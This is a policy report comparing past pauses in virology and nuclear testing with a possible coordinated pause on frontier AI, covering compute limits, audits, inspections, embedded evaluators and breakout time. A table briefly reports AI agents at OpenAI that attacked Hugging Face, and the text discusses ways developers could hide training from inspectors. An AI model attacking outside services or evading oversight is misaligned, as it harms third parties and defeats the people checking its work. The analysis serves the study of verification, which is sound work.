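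The next pause of this kind began with two teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they promoted a pause together with Paul Keim, who chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board, and modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. On 20 January 2012 they and other influenza researchers, 39 in all (Richards, *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*), announced a 60-day pause. It covered work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments with the live viruses that had already spread between ferrets (Asia Research News, *Correspondence*).

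The pause on H5N1 transmission research started everywhere on the same day but ended country by country. It was meant to last 60 days. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had finished reviewing their safety rules and others nearly had. The signatories declared the pause over on 23 January 2013, after 369 days. Scientists in the Netherlands, Canada and China could then resume, but those in the United States had to wait for their government (*Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*, Scientific American). US-funded projects in other countries also had to wait (*Scientists lift freeze on controversial flu research*, AFP, 2013).

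The countries also disagreed about what made the work safe. Canada required the highest level of containment for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people, while Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced version of the next level down to be sufficient for Fouchier's laboratory.

Journals played a smaller part in the H5N1 pause. Scientific American reported that *Science* and *Nature* would publish the ferret studies without key details if someone created a way to give those details to legitimate flu researchers. Nobody did, and after the advisory board changed its recommendation, both papers appeared in full by mid-2012, while the pause on further experiments was still in force.

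### Pauses by the US government

On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities (US government, 2014). The pause covered projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. According to a US government (2014) list of questions and answers, work under contract had stopped, while scientists with existing grants were only asked to pause voluntarily. Officials could also withhold the next instalment of a grant, but a laboratory that had just received one could have continued for months.

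The federal pause involved few laboratories. In *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, Shea (2014) counted at least 14 institutions with 18 grants or contracts, whereas the NIH institute that funded most of this research had issued 1,008 grants in a single year. The final count was 21 paused projects. NIH exempted 10 of them case by case, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, and the other 11 stayed on hold until the pause ended on 19 December 2017.

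The moratorium ended when the government adopted a new framework for reviewing gain-of-function projects before funding them. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP for *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that he would have liked to see the framework working before the government lifted the moratorium. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* quotes NIH's director, Francis Collins, as saying that the 11 remaining studies were "probably obsolete" by then.

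President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, reached much further. It covered dangerous gain-of-function research on any pathogen and required agencies to suspend funding at least until the White House science office had written a new policy. The office had 120 days to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June NIH (2025) ended its support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended its support for the rest. That summer it paused about 40 projects. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, found that at least 22 of them were about tuberculosis.

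The 120 days passed without a policy. The US government published its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It bans federal funding for experiments that are meant to produce any of seven outcomes, or have a substantial risk of doing so, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. A new independent board will review projects that might fall under the ban, normally within 90 days.

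The suspension continues after the policy's publication, until the agencies have issued guidance and the review process exists. The document gives two different deadlines for that guidance, in November 2026 and January 2027. In September, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that the 40 projects would stay suspended. Agencies must report any exceptions to the White House science office, but there appears to be no public count of them.

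| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 influenza | US funding pause | 2025 executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | 11 scientists on a National Academy committee | 39 influenza researchers | The White House and the health department | The president |
| Covered work | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Making three types of virus more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Seven kinds of outcome, with any pathogen |
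| Who stopped | Laboratories worldwide, with no known breach | The signatories, with no known breach | 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions | About 40 NIH projects, with no public count of exemptions |
| Planned length | Until a conference | 60 days | Under a year | 120 days, until a new policy |
| Actual length | Seven months, longer for some experiments | 12 months, longer with US funding | 38 months | 16 months by September 2026, and continuing |
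| What ended it | Safety rules agreed at Asilomar | The signatories' own declaration | A federal review framework | Nothing yet by September 2026 |

The three more recent pauses all overran. The H5N1 pause lasted six times as long as planned and the funding pause more than three times, while the 2026 policy took nearly four times as long to write as the order allowed. Each pause depended on officials finishing a set of rules before it could end, and the officials were not themselves harmed by the delay. The coronavirus researcher Mark Denison told the advisory board in 2014 that only a few laboratories were affected, but that they were affected significantly. Such delays may suit anyone who wants a long pause, but a scientist who has seen 60 days turn into a year will be slower to agree to another.

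### Deciding which experiments count

Berg's committee defined the forbidden work by the materials used, so a scientist could tell before starting whether an experiment would, for example, put a toxin gene into a bacterium that lacked one. The later pauses depended mainly on results, such as whether a virus would become more transmissible, which many experiments are done to find out.

In 2014 this caused confusion within days. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, received a letter telling her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses, according to WGBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). The government had not meant to stop surveillance and sent out clarifications. Two federal bodies with their own laboratories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department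 of Agriculture, reviewed their projects and concluded that none fell under the pause, according to the federal biosecurity advisory board's minutes (NSABB, *Meeting Minutes*, 2014). They may well have been right. The Department of Agriculture's researchers, for example, worked with poultry, and the pause was about mammals. But in an AI pause, a rival government would probably not accept that kind of self-assessment.

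In 2025 the dispute was about who should interpret the definition. NIH staff listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. Their principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a pause of all 40 projects on the full list, according to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension, the Treatment Action Group reports. Suspending those as well would have made the total more than five times as large under the same definition. Even the original 40 included a lot of work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

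The 2026 policy may not settle the matter. Under it, scientists have to judge whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and to consider even "epistemic" risks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, said that agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Scientists who wrongly judge their own project to be allowed risk losing federal funding for up to five years, so many will probably avoid any work close to what is banned. Their caution makes the ban more effective but also stops work that nobody meant to ban.

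### Exemptions

Nearly half of the projects in the 2014 pause received exemptions. The head of the funding agency could exempt a project after determining that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Early exemptions went to work on animal models of MERS and SARS, which scientists needed to test treatments and vaccines. Those were good reasons, particularly as MERS was then causing outbreaks in the Middle East and had no adequate animal model. But the agency that had chosen to fund a project also decided whether it was too important to stop. Collins did not see the framework that replaced the pause as a particularly significant change, since NIH had kept assessing and funding some of these experiments throughout the pause.

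The 2026 policy moves the review to a board outside the funding agencies, although the agencies still make the final decision. Research whose benefits exceed its risks can get a faster review, in 30 days or less, if it responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. An AI pause that granted exemptions on the same grounds would have trouble excluding anyone, because every frontier project can argue that its next model would help to defend computer networks, and its government may agree. A fixed limit on the number of exemptions would force officials to choose between projects, and all sides would know in advance how much work could continue.

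### Private money and foreign laboratories

In 2014, the government could only encourage privately funded scientists to join the pause. Lipsitch wanted the government to extend it to them, but a funder cannot withhold money from people it does not fund. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. The policy does go somewhat further than its predecessor, because any institution that accepts federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field against the definitions and report privately funded dangerous work once a year. A university with one federal grant must therefore disclose any dangerous work in its privately funded laboratories, while a company that has never taken federal money does not have to.

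Funding has given the US government influence over research abroad. Fouchier works in Rotterdam under Dutch law, yet the 2014 pause delayed flu experiments that he had already had approved. But this influence depends on what the funder knows. In 2016 the US non-profit EcoHealth Alliance told NIH in a progress report that its Chinese partners had already built new combinations of SARS-like viruses, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. NIH managers referred the next experiments to a committee that decided whether they fell under the pause, and the committee let them go ahead. By the account of U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against this kind of research, NIH learned about the new viruses only after they had been built.

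The 2025 order deals with this problem by ending US support for such work in countries of concern. NIH will no longer pay for experiments it can't supervise. It will also lose the ability to set conditions on those laboratories or ask them for progress reports.

Shea warned in 2014 that a moratorium could push researchers out of the field, or push the work to countries with fewer restrictions. The evidence for this is limited. Dutch and Chinese scientists could resume work sooner than those in some other countries after the H5N1 pause, but this does not show that anyone moved. High-containment laboratories are expensive to build, and a virologist who emigrates has to find a new one. Some scientists changed their methods instead. During the funding pause, Kawaoka's team used a system without live virus to study how mutations help bird flu enzymes work in mammalian cells. That was safer, and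 it prepared the team to propose live-virus experiments as soon as the pause ended. AI developers would probably do something similar, by testing ideas on small models until they could train large ones again.

### What a licensing authority adds

The Federal Select Agent Program avoids the main weakness of funding conditions because it covers laboratories regardless of who funds them. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly, and it licenses everyone in the United States who holds any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, including universities, companies and government laboratories. The FBI checks the people who will have access, inspectors visit the site, and holding a listed agent without registration can be a crime.

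In June 2019 CDC inspectors visited the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons. A flood the year before had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's wastewater, and the institute had switched to a chemical system. The inspectors found that the new system had leaks and mechanical faults and that some staff did not consistently follow containment procedures. In July the CDC suspended the institute's registration, which stopped its work with listed agents. The army said that no pathogens had escaped from the site. The institute resumed some of the work in November and returned to full operation in the spring of 2020, about eight months after the suspension.

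The CDC, a civilian health agency, stopped a military laboratory without controlling its budget or needing its agreement. It also decided when the work could restart, whereas the H5N1 signatories had ended their own pause. The laboratory already had a licence with known conditions, so nobody had to spend a year writing a policy first.

The Select Agent programme covers only the organisms on its list. MERS, one of the viruses in the 2014 pause, was not listed, so the programme could not have enforced that pause alone. A laboratory can see from a list exactly what it needs a licence for, but a list misses organisms that nobody has thought of or made yet. The 2026 funding policy replaces lists with a judgement of each project's risk, and leaves the Select Agent rules unchanged. All American scientists are therefore covered by the clear Select Agent rules, while those with federal money must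 also follow the vaguer funding policy. The same gap exists for synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialised manufacturers. A new screening policy for those orders applies only to federal grantees, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should cover the rest.

A US licence also has no force abroad, and even at home it cannot stop a secret programme that never applied for one.

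### AI research outside the big companies

Universities, start-ups, and developers who publish their models' weights do much of AI research. They form a looser network than the virologists did, and the methods that worked in biology would apply differently to each group.

Universities are the closest match to the NIH case. Many of their AI researchers depend on public grants, and a funder could suspend certain projects as NIH did. Since universities can't afford frontier training runs, a suspension would mainly affect new methods that companies might later use. Professors would usually keep their salaries and could move to another topic. Doctoral students, who have only a few years to finish a thesis, would be worse off, and some would leave for companies.

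Start-ups have no common funder. Venture capital firms compete with one another, and one that told its companies to stop would give its rivals' companies an advantage. The length of a pause is an even greater problem. A start-up with enough cash for 18 months could survive a 60-day pause, and perhaps one that overran to a year, but a 38-month pause would bankrupt it long before the end unless it had other products to sell. Founders would therefore want a firm end date or compensation before agreeing to pause. Insurers might have more influence here than in biology, because large customers often require suppliers to carry liability cover, but insurers could not act quickly.

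**Open-weight developers** can stop releasing new models, but they cannot stop work on those already released. A regulator that suspends a biology laboratory's licence can seal its freezers, but a licence for possessing a model would be almost impossible to enforce once thousands of people have downloaded it. Hosting services such as Hugging Face could refuse new uploads. This would be more effective than journals refusing papers, since AI researchers rarely wait for a journal before they publish, but a determined developer could still distribute the files in other ways.

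Researchers would also find it harder to agree among themselves than the virologists did. Thirty-nine people could speak for much of the research on H5N1 transmission, and most of them knew one another, whereas the largest machine-learning conferences attract well over 10,000 participants. Far fewer developers can train a strong open-weight model, and they could probably all attend a meeting like Asilomar. But several of the most important are Chinese companies, which would be very unlikely to sign an agreement without their government's approval.

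It might be easier to define what an AI pause covers. A limit on training compute would work like the 1974 letter, because developers can calculate before they start a run whether it will exceed the limit. A ban on models with dangerous capabilities would bring the same disputes as the later pauses about what an experiment might produce. The compute limit would need regular revision as methods improved, but that is a smaller problem than having no agreed list of what has to stop.

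### Compute as a common dependency

NIH could halt research at 14 institutions by writing letters because they all needed its money. Everyone who trains large models needs compute, and a few companies own most of it, so a halt could work through those companies. In one respect this dependency is stronger than public funding was in biology, because it includes private companies, which the funding pauses missed. A start-up that rents the same chips would be included wherever its funding comes from.

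In other respects, controlling compute is a weaker way to stop research than controlling funding. A funder knows what a project is for, because scientists have to describe it in their application. NIH could identify 18 suspect projects within weeks by searching its own files. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but often not whether the customer is training a frontier model, running an existing one or simulating the weather. Grants also need renewal, whereas a laboratory that has bought its chips can use them for years.

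The largest difference is in how much the work costs. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but modifying a public one takes very few. Suppose that a team wants to refine a model with 72 billion weights on 100 million tokens of new text. At six operations per weight per token, that takes

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. If an H100 chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would finish in about two hours. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that the draft treaty on superintelligence would leave unregistered. Even that very strict proposal would therefore not stop this kind of work, though it would make it difficult for a university or start-up to train a frontier model from scratch.

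Control over compute is probably a better way to stop new frontier models than control over public funding was to stop dangerous virology, but a much worse way to stop people from improving models that are already public. If a few hours of extra training could make one of those models dangerous, a compute limit would not prevent the work that a pause most needs to stop.

Governments could make compute more like a grant by requiring private cloud companies to collect statements from their largest customers about how they intend to use it, with a penalty for false statements. Some public supercomputing programmes, such as the European Union's EuroHPC, already allocate computing time on the basis of written proposals. Under the 2026 policy on pathogens, a scientist who deliberately files a false declaration can lose federal funding for five years. A developer that lost access to rented chips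 for that long would probably not survive.

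## Checking that work has stopped

A signed statement about how a customer will use rented chips deters cheating only if somebody can check it. The parties to a coordinated pause would have to check whether the declared sites have stopped, whether undeclared sites exist, and whether permitted work conceals forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* sorts 28 possible methods similarly, with separate groups for covert projects, declared organisations and declared chips. A developer could pass one check and fail another. It could open every registered data centre to inspectors while a contractor trained a model elsewhere, or keep all its chips in registered buildings and label a training run as serving customers.

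### Declared sites

Inspectors can start by visiting each data centre to count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed, as described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). This requires permission to enter but no new technology. Inspectors could also check the location of new chips remotely by timing how long their replies take to reach servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the replies.

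A count shows where the chips are but not what they are computing. If a pause required companies to switch their chips off, an electricity meter would be nearly enough to check compliance. AI Futures Project thinks countries that had made no preparations might have to switch off the large majority of their chips. But switching chips off would also cut off paying customers, so most proposals leave them running, and inspectors have to find out what they are computing.

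One way is to keep accounts. The developer records every job, and inspectors rerun a sample of jobs to see whether the records are true. They then add up the time the chips spent on verified work and show that too little is left over for a forbidden training run. The accounts have to be very complete. A site with 100,000 H100 chips has

100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours

in 90 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a run takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the total. Records that explained 99% of the site's activity would therefore leave room for three forbidden runs. The inspectors would also need somewhere to rerun the jobs that both sides trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

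Inspectors could instead restrict the connections between chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, chips are divided into groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything outside it. The slow connections can carry customers' questions and the model's answers, but not the corrections to the weights that chips exchange during a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code. It would not stop the chips from generating practice attempts for later reinforcement learning, because that is inference, just like answering customers' questions.

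The accounts of competing companies are harder to audit because each company has its own software and mixture of chips. But a dishonest company would also have to falsify the matching records in cloud companies' invoices, customers' bills and lenders' files. A centralised project has one set of accounts, and far fewer outsiders have records to compare with it. A national champion has ordinary suppliers and customers, though the state behind it might persuade them to support a false record. In a federated network, most laboratories have too few chips for a frontier training run, so inspectors could concentrate on the largest members unless several laboratories were training a model together.

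### Permitted work

If companies keep serving customers and doing safety research during a pause, they can disguise capability research as either. The AI Futures Project proposes reserving at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, with a different check for each share.

Auditors with the access of a privileged employee would confirm that the customer share really was used for outside customers. A customer working with the developer could still get around the rule by using the model to generate training data and selling it back to the developer. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and the auditors would check that too. AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

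For the safety share, the auditors would check that the company had published the research. They wouldn't have to decide whether it was about safety, which would be hard because most research is likely to mix safety and capabilities, and the company will understand it better than any regulator. Results and code would be public by default, with exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, and the auditors, who would see the full records, would make sure that any progress in capabilities was published. A company that used this compute to improve its models would therefore pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its rivals. The minimum safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and rise to 25% once the rules were working. However,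 companies might keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful.

Auditing errors would matter more in a complete pause than under these minimums. In Gan's model, the speed of research depends on the square root of the compute it uses. If 2% of a company's compute escaped the auditors, its share for capability research would rise from 5% to 7%, and the research would go about 18% faster. In a complete pause, the same 2% would let the company advance at

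√(0.02 / 0.50) = 0.2,

or a fifth of full speed, while its rivals stood still.

The minimums do not limit the size of a training run, however. A company with a million H100s would keep 50,000 for capability research. Those could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than 150 times the draft treaty's limit. AI Futures Project proposes that auditors also test unreleased models, so that the government could raise the minimums if capabilities grew too fast.

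The 70% rule suits companies with many outside customers. A centralised state project might mainly serve ministries and armed forces, and an auditor would struggle to distinguish a defence agency's ordinary use of a model from research on the project's behalf. The publication rule would be easiest for a federated network of universities, which publish most of their work anyway. AI Futures Project expects an agreement between countries to require deeper access, perhaps including network taps (devices that record the traffic between chips), and auditors whom both governments accept.

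### Embedded evaluators, interviews and whistleblowers

The auditors in these proposals would work much like the embedded evaluators that AI companies began to admit in 2026. These evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares them to the on-site inspectors of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers.

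| Where and when | Who | What they examined | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee, for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal AI agents | No known procedure if Anthropic had ignored the findings |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, for six days | The agents that attacked Hugging Face | No chance to query the model involved |
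| Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Mainly alignment and safeguards | Access only to what each assessment needs |

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its own conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

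METR's longest assessment at Anthropic shows how well outside auditing might work in a pause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews over eleven weeks and reviewed internal data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, which an auditor of a pause would also need. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it did not want to help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. If a pause were audited this way, a rival developer would have to rely on METR's judgement without seeing most of the key evidence for it.

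There is some reason to trust that judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR took no payment for the longer assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It is less clear that a Chinese company would accept an American non-profit as its witness, or that Anthropic would accept a Chinese one.

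OpenAI's terms are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Apollo Research, for example, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. That would at least warn the other parties to a pause, though they might not know what OpenAI had refused to confirm.

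No embedded evaluator has yet checked whether a company was keeping to a pause. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could do this in future, and recommend continuous access, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government. Even an evaluator with full access to a company's internal network will not see a cluster the company never connected to it.

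Interviews can reveal work that leaves no trace on the network. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of agreement. The draft treaty relies on them to enforce its ban on some algorithmic research, which may need very few chips, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Interviewing 10,000 of them for an hour every quarter would take 40,000 hours a year, which 40 interviewers could cover by working 1,000 hours each. The interviewers would cost little compared with a data centre, but a researcher whose government is hiding the work may have good reason to lie.

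Where companies compete, researchers who report a violation can find another employer, and rivals will welcome the report. AI Futures Project lists representatives of other companies among the possible auditors. Staff at a national champion or a centralised project may have no other employer in the country to move to, and the state can prosecute them for revealing secrets. University researchers in a federated network talk to one another constantly, which makes secrets harder to keep but also produces many rumours for inspectors to follow up.

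### Undeclared sites

Inspectors can only check data centres they know about. Scher and Thiergart would mainly track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips but many buildings could house them. If inspectors controlled all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

That initial search would be large. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Intelligence agencies probably know more. The search also gets harder as the sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 7,000 H100s each. For sites with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s,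 the range is 1,325 to 30,000, counting only buildings that their owners describe as data centres. The search might even have to include the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect data centres there.

Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, makes smaller sites worth hiding, and so do better algorithms. The draft treaty's authors, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate from past trends that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. The size of the clusters that inspectors have to monitor shrinks at the same rate, so after three years it is

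3 × 3 × 3 = 27

times smaller. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit for a training run. After three years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 67 days. To keep the original level of assurance, inspectors would have to monitor anything more powerful than 0.6 of an H100, which is less than one chip.

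This is why Scher and his colleagues would also restrict algorithmic research. If the restrictions worked, the monitoring threshold would shrink more slowly, but inspectors would depend more on interviews and less on counting chips. Threefold is also at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites for algorithmic progress, so the threshold could shrink much faster without restrictions.

To hide a large cluster from its own government, a company would have to buy the chips, find a building, arrange for power and pay its staff without attracting attention. A state can hide a project from another state far more easily, whether the project belongs to a national champion or a ministry, because it controls the customs service, the grid and the police. In a federated network, a small illegal cluster is hard to find because it may look much like hundreds of legitimate university clusters.

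### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

In autumn 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They had signed no treaty, and no inspectors visited the test sites. Each government announced its own suspension, and its weapons complex obeyed. The United States carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before the 31 October deadline.

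The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs on 1 and 3 November. American instruments detected them, and on 7 November President Eisenhower said that the explosions had released the United States from its commitment, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. None of the three countries is known to have carried out another nuclear explosion until September 1961.

Atmospheric nuclear tests could be detected from thousands of kilometres away because they produced pressure waves, and radioactive debris that the wind carried across borders. Training an AI model produces nothing comparable. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but running models for customers does too.

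Underground nuclear tests are a closer match for hidden AI work. In August 1958 scientists from both sides concluded that about 170 land stations and ten ships could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more. Within months, data from new American tests showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. American physicists then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to about 300. The negotiators could not agree on how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. AI negotiators might similarly agree to ban training at very large sites but fail to agree about small ones.

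It was also unclear what work the moratorium permitted. From 1960 Los Alamos secretly carried out a few dozen experiments in which a small amount of nuclear material reacted briefly, and the fission released less energy than a pound of TNT. The US government decided that these did not count as nuclear tests. The experiments were mainly about weapon safety, but Soviet officials might have interpreted them differently if they had known.

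Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July 1961 that nuclear testing would resume that autumn. The Soviet government announced the decision publicly at the end of August, which surprised the US government. Tests resumed on 1 September, and the Soviet Union exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests.

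Central control had allowed both complexes to stop promptly, but it also let the Soviet complex spend seven weeks preparing to resume without the US government learning of the decision. The US government detected the resumption immediately, but its own laboratories were not ready to do the same. The parties to an AI pause would likewise need to know both how quickly they could detect a violation and how quickly they could restart their own work.

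### Breakout time

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* puts numbers on this problem. Breakout time in Gan's model is the time a follower needs to reach the frontier where the leader has stopped. Let *G*₀ be the gap in capability between them, *a* the amount by which the follower's own research closes the gap each month, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, for example from published methods. The follower catches up in

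*T* = (1/*δ*) · ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)

months. Learning from the leader is fast at first, but it slows as the gap narrows and there is less left to learn. Suppose that the follower initially gains 3.9 times as much from the leader as from its own research, and that *δ* is 0.132. Then

*T* = ln(4.9) / 0.132 ≈ 12 months,

although the follower was only about six months behind when the leader stopped.

This formula holds *a* constant, which is unrealistic if both sides keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's fuller model, compute doubles every six months. Because of diminishing returns, the follower's research capacity doubles only every year, so after 24 months it has quadrupled. With *a* multiplied by four, the simple formula gives about 5.2 months. The fuller model, in which research also speeds up while the follower is catching up, gives 5.74 months.

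| Month of the pause when the follower breaks out | Months it needs to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter it, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.7% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 6.7% |

The last column comes from a game in which each country weighs the benefits of the pause against those of a secret advance. At the start, a 32% chance of being caught before drawing level is enough to deter the follower, because it also values the pause. As breakout time shrinks, inspectors must find violations sooner, which costs more. With Gan's illustrative values, neither country will pay for a detection rate above 5.6% a month. The pause therefore stops being worth its cost in month 18.9, when breakout time falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the two countries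 would never agree to a pause.

A slow response also shortens the pause. If the leader needs two months to restart, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If it needed nearly eight months, as the United States did for atmospheric tests in 1961–62, breakout time would have to be over 14 months, but in Gan's example it starts at only 12. A government that depended on competing companies might restart quickly if the companies had kept their research teams together, but some staff would probably have moved to other work.

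Several of these assumptions are questionable. The example assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, but the world's total has been growing only threefold a year, so breakout time may shrink more slowly. Gan also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In the same model, a follower that breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The breakout therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it enables a cyberattack.

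In the model, a follower that had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A pause between two evenly matched national champions would therefore need more monitoring than one between a clear leader and a distant follower.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* applies the same idea to a much longer pause. In this scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both countries declare their compute, inspectors count the chips, training takes place only in audited clusters, and all AI research becomes public. The five-year pause is nearly twice as long as Gan's example allows even when monitoring is cheap. AI Futures Project recognises that unused compute would build up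 and could cause very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement meant to deprive both sides of their chips in that event. Limiting the number of new chips during the pause would be less drastic and would address the problem earlier, but chip makers and their customers would object.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soon afterwards its government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Many of its institutes secretly developed anthrax, plague and other diseases as weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director, later estimated that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees at about 40 sites. Many employees did not know the purpose of their work, because managers told them only what they needed to know and gave them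 cover stories.

Biopreparat's civilian work was partly real, which made the deception hard to expose. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, much as the same chips can run a model for customers or train a new one. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was outside Biopreparat but part of the same weapons effort. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years.

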